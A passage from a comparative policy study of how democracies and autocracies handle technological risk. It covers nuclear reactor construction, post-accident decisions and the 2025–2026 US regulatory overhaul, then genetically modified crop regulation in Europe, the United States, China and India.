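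However, the association with decentralisation was no longer statistically significant in Benson's strictest check, which compared only reactors of the same model. Decentralised countries may build reactors with extra safety systems that take longer to install and that the data do not record. Alternatively, the check may be too demanding, because many models appear in only one country or in a few similar ones, which leaves few cases where a centralised and a decentralised country built the same model. The data are not sufficient to determine which explanation is right.

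Asia offers some evidence against the theory. India is one of the more decentralised countries in the sample, but it has greatly reduced the time it takes to build heavy-water reactors of its own design. China scores as more decentralised than Japan or South Korea and still builds quickly.

Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, compared the costs of different types of power station in a sample of 1,340 projects. In democracies, decentralisation raised the cost of nuclear, hydroelectric and coal plants but made no difference to gas and oil plants. If decentralised countries were simply expensive places to build, all their power stations should cost more. For nuclear and hydroelectric plants, the effect was larger in more democratic countries, which makes sense if local governments obstruct a plant mainly when local voters can punish them for accepting it. Wind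 and solar farms do not fit the pattern, since decentralisation raised their costs in partial democracies and lowered them in the most advanced ones.

If decentralisation slows construction, a simple comparison of regime types could be misleading. The United States, Canada and Germany are federal democracies, while France and Japan are centralised ones. A sample with many reactors in federal democracies could make democracy appear to slow construction when the cause was local control over permits.

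### What happens after an accident

Fuhrmann (2012), in *Splitting Atoms*, studied reactor construction in 129 countries from 1965 to 2000, a period that includes the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Major accidents substantially reduced the probability that a country would build a reactor, especially in democracies and in countries that had not invested in nuclear power before.

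Other studies disagree about whether accidents delayed reactor construction. Thurner et al. and Csereklyei et al. found that the two accidents did not add a separate delay, while Benson found that accidents did affect building times. These studies mostly measure how long reactors took to build, not whether governments chose to start new ones. A government could finish the reactors it had already begun on schedule and still decide against starting more.

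Brutschin and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Fuhrmann's, because they found that accidents had little effect on whether countries built a first reactor. They looked for an accident's effect only in the year it happened and the next two years. Reactors take about seven years to build, so any reactor that a country connected to the grid in that time was already under construction before the accident. They also found no significant effect in a regression on construction starts, which avoids this problem. But they did not test whether democracies reacted differently from autocracies.

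Their data do contain a hint that democracies reacted more to accidents. Only three countries, all autocracies, began building a first sizeable reactor within two years of a major accident: China in 1987, after Chernobyl, and the United Arab Emirates in 2012 and Belarus in 2013, after Fukushima. Three cases are weak evidence, especially since few democracies without reactors still needed one.

Saturated markets could also explain part of Fuhrmann's finding. Most rich democracies that wanted nuclear power had it by the 1980s, and Csereklyei and colleagues note that the American industry was struggling with overcapacity and rising costs even before Three Mile Island. Some of the projects that democracies did not start after 1979 would probably not have gone ahead even without the accident. Still, the best-supported difference in this research is that democracies react more strongly to accidents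 than autocracies do, which is what one would expect if elected governments respond to public dread. The evidence on adoption and building time is too contradictory to settle either question.

A reaction to an accident comes too late to pass the test of timing, and refusing to build new reactors does not affect those already running. After Three Mile Island and Fukushima, democracies with large nuclear industries did not all make the same decision about their existing reactors.

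## Nuclear power: decisions in the United States, France, Germany and Japan

The United States, France, West Germany and Japan built most of their reactors from the same family of American designs, which use ordinary water as a coolant. They had the same research on accidents, and all four held free elections throughout. France built dozens of reactors and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. American utilities placed their last reactor orders of the twentieth century in 1978. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. Japan switched off all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and has restarted fewer than half.

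### Where opponents could intervene

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in the United States, France, West Germany and Sweden. To explain why the results differed, he looked at how easily outsiders could influence government policy as it was being made, and how well the government could then carry it out. Differences among the promoters could not explain the results, because much the same alliance of companies and officials promoted reactors in all four countries at first.

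| | Government carries out policy easily | Government has difficulty carrying out policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open to outsiders | Sweden | United States |
| Closed to outsiders | France | West Germany |

In March 1974, a few months after oil prices quadrupled, French Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a large reactor programme without a vote in parliament. The state owned the main utility, Électricité de France, and the licensing procedure gave local people little chance to object. Protest was widespread in France too, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, but the programme went ahead. After the Socialists came to power in 1981, they allowed local referendums on nuclear projects. Kitschelt thought this reform much weaker than it sounded, because regional bodies could overrule the results, and the government and the utility threatened uncooperative regions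 with economic hardship.

West Germany's government also gave outsiders fairly little say in making policy, but it needed others to carry the policy out. State governments issued the licences, and judges could suspend them. Opponents used the licensing process, the courts and legal provisions on nuclear waste disposal to delay construction. American opponents could also intervene earlier, through Congress, public hearings and state agencies. In Sweden the argument took place mostly within and between the political parties.

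Courts seldom stopped a reactor for good. Kitschelt found that, as of 1986, appeals courts in the United States and West Germany had not permanently revoked any licence. Lawsuits mattered because the delays were expensive for companies paying interest on half-built plants.

Another explanation is that governments shield nuclear power from protest when their countries lack strong oil companies. This fits France and the United States, but Kitschelt replied that West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries, and neither managed to shield nuclear power as France did.

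Kitschelt's table has only one country in each cell, so almost any other difference between the four could also explain the results. Rucht, in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, compared three of the same countries and found the idea of an opportunity structure too simplistic. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* tested a broader set of causes in 18 rich countries over the period before Chernobyl. It found that institutions affected what the movements achieved, but so did public opinion, conflict among elites and how feasible the movements' goals were. A later comparison, *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, found that neither a critical public nor large protests were enough to change policy. This weakens the claim that voters can make a democracy slow down, because many voters wanted to slow nuclear power and their governments often continued anyway.

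### American costs before and after Three Mile Island

Reactor licensing in the United States had slowed well before March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but many people blame it, and the rules that followed, for ending reactor construction in the country. The original licensing rules, which date from 1956 according to a 2026 announcement by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), required a utility to obtain a construction permit and later, with the plant nearly finished, a separate operating licence. In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that regulators had to review each plant's environmental effects in full. Licensing nearly stopped for more than a year while regulators rewrote their procedures.

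American utilities had lost interest in new reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Their orders peaked in 1973 and then collapsed, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1974. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but after the oil crisis it grew by about 3% a year, and utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned. Rules written after 1979 could not have caused the collapse in orders in 1975, although slower licensing in the early 1970s may have contributed.

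The effects of regulation and interest rates are harder to separate, because regulatory delays cost more when interest rates are high. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a plant in equal instalments, one in the middle of each year, and pays interest until the plant opens. If construction takes 6 years and the interest rate is 5%, interest adds about $160 million. Doubling the construction time raises this to about $360 million, while raising the rate to 12% instead raises it to about $430 million. With both changes, interest comes to about $1.13 billion, more than the utility spent on the plant. This is an increase of about $970 million, compared with $470 million for the sum of the two separate effects, so roughly half of the increase arises only when both changes occur. American utilities faced both longer construction times and higher interest rates around 1980, when banks' prime lending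 rate passed 20%.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC issued no new operating licences for about a year. It required better training for operators, changes to control rooms and instruments, and evacuation plans for the surrounding area. The evacuation requirement gave local governments a new way to block a plant. Suffolk County, on Long Island in New York, refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant. The completed plant had cost more than $5 billion, but it never went into commercial operation.

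Shoreham's neighbours avoided the risk of an accident, but at very high cost. The changes at other plants were probably better value. No American power reactor has had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. The fleet's output also rose from under 60% of its maximum in the late 1970s to about 90% by the early 2000s, so plants could run efficiently under stricter rules. Serious accidents are too rare, however, to tell from this record how many the new rules prevented.

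### Germany's reversals

The institutions Kitschelt describes change slowly, so they cannot easily explain why Germany changed direction three times in eleven years. Bratt (2012), in *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, attributes much of this change to coalition politics. In 2000 Gerhard Schröder, the Social Democratic chancellor, began a gradual phase-out under pressure from the Greens, his junior coalition partner. Angela Merkel, the Christian Democratic chancellor from 2005, opposed the phase-out but governed with the Social Democrats until 2009. In 2010, with a different partner, Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives because it had concluded that wind and solar power could not meet demand.

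Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered a temporary shutdown of Germany's seven reactors built before 1980. The accident had not made German reactors more dangerous, and no German plant faces a tsunami like Japan's, but it had alarmed voters. Later that month, Merkel's Christian Democrats lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which they had governed for almost six decades, to a coalition led by the Greens. In May, she promised that by 2022 Germany would close all 17 of its reactors, which supplied more than a quarter of its electricity.

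Germany's phase-out survived changes of government and an energy crisis. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas supplies, the government let the last three reactors run past the end of 2022, and they closed on 15 April 2023. The policy was therefore durable, and Germany also acted before it had an accident of its own. Whether the phase-out made Germans safer depends on what replaced the reactors.

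### The coal that replaced German reactors

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, studied the closure of more than half of Germany's nuclear capacity after Fukushima. They used hourly power plant records and a machine learning model to estimate how other plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports on an earlier version, which put the total at $12.2 billion, including $8.7 billion for pollution, or about $8 million for each death.

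Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. By 2011 the world's power reactors had operated for a combined total of about 14,000 years, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident about every 700 years. If an accident cost €500 billion, the expected loss would be about €0.7 billion a year. An accident would have to cost about €2 trillion for closing the ten reactors to break even at the study's lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost.

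The figure of 1,100 deaths is uncertain because the economists inferred it from the extra pollution, the number of people exposed to it and earlier research on its effects. It also depends on what the 2011 decision is compared with. Under the plan of 2000, many of these reactors would have closed by the early 2020s anyway, so compared with that plan, the 2011 decision would have caused extra deaths only until then. Germany could also have avoided much of the harm by closing coal plants before reactors. Even so, closing reactors while coal plants had spare capacity probably killed more people than it saved.

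Germany spent heavily to give up nuclear power, a technology it was good at, partly because its voters feared a reactor accident most. Coal smoke, whose victims nobody can identify, does not inspire such dread. The decision shows that a democracy can make a large sacrifice for safety, but this sacrifice probably made people less safe.

### Japan after Fukushima

In 2010 Japan got about 30% of its electricity from reactors, and its industry ministry planned to reach 50% by 2030. In July 2011, four months after the Fukushima accident, Prime Minister Naoto Kan announced a phase-out, but the chief cabinet secretary described this as Kan's "private view". Kan's successor, Yoshihiko Noda, also promised a gradual phase-out but said some reactors would have to restart. Meanwhile, reactors shut down one after another for maintenance and safety tests, and the authorities withheld permission to restart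 them while the public was hostile. By May 2012 all of them were off. Two later ran for about a year, but lasting restarts did not begin until August 2015.

According to Bratt, Japan's government told factories to run at night and at weekends, and extra fuel imports threatened to cost up to $30 billion a year. In 2011 Japan had its first trade deficit in more than three decades. Oil and gas replaced much of the lost electricity, and air pollution from gas is far less deadly than that from coal, so the German estimate of deaths does not directly apply to Japan.

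Japan used part of the delay to improve its reactors. A new, more independent regulator, established in 2012, required stronger defences against earthquakes and tsunamis and better backup power. The accident suggests that such measures matter. The Fukushima Daini plant, seven miles south of the one that melted down, went through the same earthquake and tsunami without a meltdown. Bratt credits its newer design, although Daini also kept a working power line to the grid, which the other plant lost. In 2024 the regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

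Before 2011, opponents in Japan had few ways to stop a plant. Afterwards, utilities could not in practice restart a reactor without the consent of the prefecture's governor, and judges occasionally intervened. In 2016 a court in Otsu barred two reactors at Takahama from operating even though they had passed the new safety review, but a higher court reversed the order a year later. By early 2026 utilities had restarted 15 of Japan's 33 usable reactors. The latest was at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which belongs to the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. The government no longer aimed to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible, and wanted it to supply about 20% of electricity in 2040.

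Bratt argued that Fukushima mostly strengthened existing political and economic tendencies. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a recent phase-out plan, while India and South Korea, both democracies, continued their ambitious building programmes. Japan fits this argument less well, since its government had wanted far more reactors until the accident. France kept its fleet. A 2015 law set a target of cutting nuclear power to half of the country's electricity, but parliament dropped the target in 2023. Democracies with the same evidence about Fukushima made very different choices, and several later reversed them.

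### The American overhaul

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the order gave the agency nine months to propose a complete revision of its rules and 18 months to finish it. The 18 months ended on 23 November 2026. The administration also wants the NRC to decide on each new reactor within 18 months, where approvals used to take several years. It aims to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to power data centres for AI.

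Congress and the NRC had also been trying to make licensing easier. In 1989 the NRC began letting utilities apply for permission to build and operate a plant in one step, which reduced the risk of another Shoreham. A 2019 law required another licensing process suited to new designs, and the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the agency to work faster.

| Rule | Stage reached | What it changes |
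|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Final, March 2026 | Adds a licensing process for reactors of any type |
| Federal test data | Final, October 2026 | Lets applicants use results from government demonstration reactors |
| Contested hearings | Final, October 2026 | Sets schedules for opponents' challenges |
| Advisory committee | Direct final, November 2026 | Narrows outside experts' reviews |
| Reactor licensing and oversight | Proposed, July 2026 | Revises rules from siting to licence renewal |
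| Radiation protection | Proposed, July 2026 | Drops the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable |

Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls the test data rule the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Applicants must still show how their design and site differ from the demonstration.

The hearings rule affects opponents more. Hearings often took years, and the NRC now aims to complete most within about a year and the simplest in six months (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule*, 2026). They will also begin while NRC staff are still reviewing the application. The standards for a licence stay the same, but opponents will have less of the staff's analysis to draw on and will lose much of the power to delay that made litigation useful in the 1970s.

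The NRC's advisory committee of independent experts reviews reactor safety. In March 2026 the NRC listed a planned rule to rescind functions of the committee. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the version issued in November directs the committee towards novel designs and safety-significant issues. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. A direct final rule takes effect without an earlier proposal unless it draws serious objections.

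The NRC did not finish the whole revision by the deadline. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, had told Reuters in September that the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). The radiation rule was still a proposal in early December.

### Dropping "as low as reasonably achievable"

For about 50 years, anyone using radioactive materials under an NRC licence has had to keep doses below fixed limits and reduce them further, to levels "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) notes that countries around the world have adopted the same principle. In July 2026, the NRC announced a proposal to keep the limits but drop the requirement to reduce doses further. It argued that ALARA can add cost and complexity "without a measurable safety benefit".

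Nieh's main complaint is that nobody knows what "reasonably" requires. Nieh told reporters that designers deciding how much shielding to install are "trying to hit a moving target", according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). Nieh expected little change at existing plants, which have had their procedures for decades, and more at new ones. A 2025 report from Idaho National Laboratory went further and also argued for higher dose limits, while other experts warned against "loosening the protections".

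Under the proposal, operators would have to do more as workers' doses approach the limit, which would stay at 5 rem a year (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026, *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*). A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and an average American receives about 0.6 rem a year, mostly from natural sources and medical scans. As existing rules require, operators would have to train workers who are likely to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor individual doses above 0.5 rem.

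The NRC is only partly right to say that the radiation limits are unchanged. A worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year if the five-year total did not exceed 25 rem, and this would require less paperwork than the current exception for special tasks. Companies could apply for higher limits for members of the public. The threshold for radioactive emissions would rise from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year.

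The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the science the NRC accepts. Trump had told the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every extra dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer proportionally. The NRC did so and kept it as the best available model. Under that model, cutting a worker's dose from 2 rem to 1 prevents as much cancer as cutting it from 5 to 4, but a limit of 5 rem does not require any reduction in doses already below it.

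Cost-benefit analysis may preserve some of these reductions. One NRC document values each person-rem avoided at $5,200, in 2014 dollars. Shielding that spares 100 workers 0.1 rem each a year avoids 10 person-rem, worth $52,000, so it would be justified if it cost $40,000 a year but not if it cost $80,000. How many of the reductions remain will depend largely on guidance that the NRC has yet to finish, and on how far companies keep reducing doses without a general duty to do so.

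Critics also doubt that the NRC can still refuse a reactor the White House wants. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, wrote in September that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because the agency must now submit regulatory changes to the White House. Nieh rejected this, telling Murphy that the NRC makes its own decisions and "will not issue a decision if it's not safe". No reactor approved under the full set of new rules has operated yet, so the dispute can't be settled by a safety record. But the United States is giving up precautions it kept for half a century, at a time when it wants more electricity and has had no serious reactor accident for decades. That is evidence that democratic restraint does not reliably last, even if some of the precautions were not worth their cost.

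The overhaul may also save less time than its supporters hope. Licensing the two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about four years, from 2008 to 2012, and the first did not begin commercial operation until 2023. An 18-month approval would have shortened that fifteen-year process by about two and a half years.

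## Genetically modified crops in Europe, the United States and China

In *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, Bernauer (2003) asked whether genetically modified crops would revolutionise food production or end up like nuclear energy, "one of the most unpopular and uneconomical innovations in history". Adoption has since varied by country. American and Brazilian farmers now grow modified varieties on more than 90% of their maize land, while European farmers grow only one type of modified maize, mostly in Spain. Chinese farmers have grown modified cotton since 1997, but their government did not license companies to produce modified maize and soybean seed until the end of 2023.

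### What the crops are and how risky they have proved

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by changing its DNA in the laboratory. The methods date from the 1970s, when researchers learned to move genes between organisms. Their first uses were in medicine, according to Moschini's review of crop biotechnology, and human insulin from GM bacteria went on sale in 1982.

Most GM crops in use resist insects, tolerate a herbicide, or both. Bt crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes the plant produce a protein lethal to certain insects. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Gene editing, a newer method, usually alters DNA that the plant already has and need not leave any foreign gene behind. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger,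 Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the editing tool CRISPR, has compared it to a surgical scalpel.

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine examined more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. The European Commission had reached much the same conclusion in 2010, after funding 25 years of research. The American committee did find that weeds had evolved resistance where farmers relied too heavily on one weedkiller, a serious problem for farming. In 2014 the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and estimated that GM crops had, on average, raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%.

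Regulators in the 1990s had little of this evidence, so caution was more reasonable then than it looks now. A country that still keeps the older GM crops out probably does little for its people's health, and it gives up some yield.

### Judging the product or the process

In 1986 the Reagan administration published a framework that divided the regulation of biotechnology among existing agencies under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture checks whether a plant could become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates the protein in a Bt plant as a pesticide, and the FDA oversees food. Officials were to judge each product by its properties rather than the method that produced it. In 1992 the FDA decided that most GM foods needed no special approval. Companies don't have to consult the agency before a sale, but they nearly always do.

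The European Community passed a directive in 1990 that covered any organism made by genetic modification (GM), whatever its properties. It required the maker of a product to show a regulator that it was safe enough before selling it. Laws passed in 2001 and 2003 added monitoring after approval and required each business in the food chain to record which of its ingredients are GM. They also required a label on food if more than 0.9% of any ingredient comes from GM crops.

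Cooking oil shows how far the two approaches differ. Refining removes practically all the DNA and protein from soybean oil, so oil from GM beans is the same as oil from other beans. Europe still requires a label on oil from GM beans because its rule is based on how the oil was made. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed don't need a label. This exemption matters a great deal to European livestock farmers, who import about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, most of it GM.

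### The halt in European approvals

European regulators approved a few GM crops in the mid-1990s and then stopped in October 1998. In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and traceability. The EU never passed a law to halt approvals, and companies could still apply, but their applications stalled. This moratorium ended in May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn called Bt11.

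By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization. Its panel ruled in 2006 that Europe had caused "undue delay" in 24 of 27 applications. It also ruled against six member states for banning EU-approved crops without basing the bans on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether Europe was entitled to require approval.

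The ruling changed little on European farms. Since 2004 the Commission has approved dozens of GM crops for import but almost none for planting. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation without having to show a safety risk, and 17 of them did so across their whole territory.

### Public fear and mad cow disease

In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, the EU's regular opinion poll, 61% of respondents opposed encouraging the development of GM food and 23% supported it. GM food has several features of a dread risk, because people cannot see the modification, did not choose it and do not know its long-term effects. The first GM crops also benefited farmers and seed companies but offered shoppers nothing. Europeans have much more readily accepted medical uses of the same technology, such as GM insulin, which directly benefits the diabetics who inject it.

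GM soybeans also arrived in Europe at a bad time. In March 1996, after years of reassuring the public, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating infected beef. That autumn, American shipments of mixed GM and ordinary soybeans reached European ports. Officials who had been wrong about beef were now saying the soybeans were safe. Skogstad, in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, argues that a crisis in the EU gave more authority to opponents of GM crops, who linked the crops' novelty and risks to demands for transparency, accountability and public participation.

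Mad cow disease cannot be the whole explanation. The European directive that singled out genetic modification dates from 1990, six years before the beef announcement. Austria did not find a case of the disease until 2001, yet in 1997 about a fifth of its voters signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. Britain had far more infected cattle than any other country, but its government was not one of the five that blocked approvals. From 1996, British shoppers also bought well over a million cans of clearly labelled GM tomato purée, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind.

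American opinion of GM food is less favourable than American policy suggests. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 20 countries in 2019 and 2020, 38% of Americans said GM food was unsafe to eat and 27% said it was safe. The United States also had a GM food scandal in 2000, when campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals, in taco shells sold in supermarkets. Companies recalled hundreds of products, but American regulation changed little. Public fear was stronger in Europe, but something else must have determined how much it affected policy.

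### Supermarkets, farmers and pesticide makers

In *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, Bernauer and Meins (2003) attribute the difference between Europe and the United States to how well the groups with a stake in the rules could organise. Campaigners such as Greenpeace had an advantage in Europe because a few large, brand-conscious supermarket chains sell most of the food there. The British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and its bigger competitors followed within about a year. Changing suppliers cost a supermarket little compared with what it might have lost by ignoring its customers. Once the shops had switched, food manufacturers and farmers had little reason to fight for crops they could not sell, so the seed companies had few allies in arguing for approval.

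American seed companies, farmers and processors all opposed labels on GM food, which would have forced growers and grain merchants to keep GM and ordinary harvests apart at every stage. Farmers had taken up GM soybeans and maize quickly after 1996, and a large part of the harvest depended on them by the time a campaign against the crops gathered strength. Congress passed a labelling law only in 2016, overriding a stricter one that Vermont had already introduced. In Wilson's terms, American policy looks like client politics, in which a few organised groups gain a lot while a small, uncertain risk is spread over everyone else. In Europe, campaigners acted as Wilson's entrepreneurs by organising the wider public.

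The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman proposed in 2004 that European pesticide makers also gained from restrictions on GM crops. Bt crops replace insecticides, and glyphosate-tolerant crops let farmers replace several weedkillers with glyphosate, whose leading seller was the American company Monsanto. European firms had big pesticide businesses and were behind in GM seeds, so delay protected their pesticide sales.

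This is good evidence that the companies had a motive, but it doesn't show that they acted on it. In public they asked for faster approvals, and several were waiting for decisions on their own GM crops. The moratorium ended with the approval of Bt11, a sweetcorn owned by the Swiss company Syngenta. The restrictions may have cost European pesticide makers less than they cost Monsanto, which would explain why the European companies did not lobby harder, but supermarkets seem to have mattered more.

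### How a minority could stop approvals

The EU's voting rules also helped opponents. National governments voted on each crop, and larger countries had more votes. In 1999 the 15 member states had 87 votes in total. Approval required a qualified majority of 62, so any group with 26 could block it. France and Italy had 10 votes each, Greece 5, Denmark 3 and Luxembourg 2, which gave the five governments 30 votes, enough to block approval. No American state had comparable power over a federal agency's decision.

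However, the rules did not make a moratorium inevitable. If governments did not reach a majority for or against a crop, the decision passed to the Commission, which could approve the crop itself. It had done so in January 1997 for a Bt maize that only France among the member states had supported. The reaction was hostile, and Austria and Luxembourg soon banned the maize. By June 1999 the Commission was also weak, because all its members had resigned that March over mismanagement. It could have used the same power during the moratorium but chose not to. After 2004 it repeatedly used this power to approve imports.

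Voting rules therefore explain how a minority could delay a crop, but the five-year halt also depended on the Commission's unwillingness to overrule governments facing angry voters. The three explanations complement each other. Campaigners drew on public fear, supermarkets split the industry's side, and the voting rules turned opposition in a few countries into a halt for all member states.

### China's fourteen-year wait

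China adopted GM cotton early and widely. By 2005, some 6.4 million small farmers were growing Bt cotton on 8.2 million acres, about two-thirds of the country's cotton land, according to Global Farmer Network's *China Imports Biotech Corn from the U.S*. The government had also paid for much of the research on GM food crops.

A company that wants to sell GM seed in China needs a biosafety certificate, the registration of each variety and a licence to produce the seed. In 2009 the agriculture ministry issued certificates for two strains of insect-resistant rice and for a maize that helps livestock digest phosphates. MIT Technology Review's *Chinese GMO Research Outpaces Approvals* (2014) describes rumours that then spread in online chat rooms, claiming that home-grown GM crops and imported GM grain endangered health and the environment. It also reports that, five years after the certificates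 were issued, cotton and papaya were still the only GM crops farmers grew on a large scale. In 2016 the government pledged to bring GM maize and soybeans to market by 2020. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Issues Annual Agricultural Biotechnology Report for China* notes that at the end of 2017 the government had still approved no major GM food or feed crop for planting.

China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but they seem to have responded to public opinion on GM crops. In a national survey that Kai Cui and Sharon Shoemaker published in 2018, 47% of respondents had a negative view of GM food and 12% a positive one. About 14% thought it was a form of bioterrorism against China. In *GM Soybeans And China's Food Security Dilemma*, Donnellon-May attributes the slow rollout to public opposition, driven by worries about biosafety and distrust of the government. Chinese people had reason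 for this distrust. In 2008, milk powder that producers had adulterated with the chemical melamine made about 300,000 infants ill, and officials at first kept the problem quiet. The Communist Party bases its claim to rule on competence, so it may fear another food scandal as much as an elected government would.

Protecting domestic seed companies might explain some of China's delay after 2009, although the rice that got a certificate that year was already Chinese. China bars foreign companies from breeding GM crops or producing GM seed in the country, and the delay gave Chinese companies time to develop their own varieties. As in Europe, the restriction applied to growing GM crops, not eating them. China imports more than 100 million tonnes of maize and soybeans a year, mostly GM varieties for animal feed.

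China's government changed course when food security became a higher priority. It approved 37 GM maize and 14 GM soybean varieties in October 2023, then 27 more maize and 3 more soybean varieties in March 2024, according to South China Morning Post's *6 things to know about China's GM food development* (2024). Companies also needed licences to produce the seed. USDA's *China Issues Third Round of Genetically Engineered Corn Seed Production* (2025) reports 26 licences in December 2023, 13 in December 2024 and 30 in November 2025.

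| Year | Area of GM maize in China |
|---|---|
| 2023 | About 0.27 million hectares planned |
| 2024 | About 0.7 million hectares |
| 2025 | 2.7 to 3.3 million hectares expected |

Even the highest figure for 2025 is only about 7% of China's maize land. Chu and Cao (2025), in *China ramps up GM corn planting*, report that the state controls seed sales and planting so tightly that companies find it hard to plan and have built up a glut of seed. Their industry sources said yields fell by 10% to 20% in some regions that tried GM maize in 2022 and 2023, partly because companies had rushed seeds to market before adapting them to local conditions. The government has not published those results. In a democracy with a free farming press, they would have been harder to keep from farmers deciding what to plant.

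### What comparisons of more countries find

Vigani and Olper (2013), in *GMO standards, endogenous policy and the market for information*, built an index of how restrictive each country's GM rules are, combining scores for six parts of the rules, including approval, labelling and traceability. They then looked for the causes of differences in restrictiveness among 55 countries. The structure of a country's farming and its institutions both mattered. The 2012 version also lists a country's trade position, the gains it could expect from growing the crops and its consumers' aversion to risk. The main result was that whether the mass media were publicly or privately owned had an important influence on how strict the rules were.

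Media ownership overlaps with regime type because autocracies usually own or control the main broadcasters, but the overlap is imperfect because many democracies also have large public broadcasters. The result suggests that how people hear about a risk affects policy, but it leaves open whether elections do. Counting countries separately is also a problem because EU members share most of their GM rules, so two dozen of them are closer to one decision than to 24. Vigani and Olper partly address this by adjusting for the tendency of neighbouring countries to resemble each other.

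Some governments may restrict GM crops because the countries they export to do. Vigani, Raimondi and Olper (2010), in *GMO Regulations, International Trade and the Imperialism of Standards*, found that countries trade less with each other when their GM rules differ. The estimated effect was four times as large once they accounted for trade's influence on the rules. They read this as a sign that large importers determine the rules in developing countries. An African government that bans GM maize may therefore be protecting its exports to Europe, regardless of what its voters or military rulers think of the crop.

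Individual countries' GM policies do not follow regime type either. Russia, an autocracy, banned planting GM crops in 2016, and 70% of Russians told Pew that GM food was unsafe. Brazil's courts blocked GM soybeans for years, but farmers planted seed smuggled from Argentina until the government gave in and legalised it.

India, a democracy, is the closest match to China. It approved Bt cotton in 2002, and its regulator cleared an insect-resistant aubergine in October 2009, about two months after China issued its rice certificates. India's environment minister then held public hearings and in February 2010 imposed a moratorium that is still in place. India made its decision openly, unlike China, but both countries kept a GM food crop out of the fields after their own scientists had approved it.

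### Europe's new law on gene-edited plants

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with newer gene-editing techniques fall under the EU's GM legislation. A breeder who switched off a single gene with CRISPR would have to follow the same procedure as one who inserted a gene from a bacterium. Much older varieties, which breeders had made by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants, remained exempt. The US Department of Agriculture had said four months earlier that it would not regulate edited plants that conventional breeding could have produced. In December 2024, however, a US federal court struck down the rule that contained the department's exemptions.

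The European Commission proposed lighter rules for gene-edited plants in July 2023. The resulting regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the Commission. It sorts plants made with what the EU calls new genomic techniques (NGTs) into two categories.

| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could have produced | Those with more extensive or complex changes |
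| Before sale | Officials verify that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labels | On seed only | As for other GM products |

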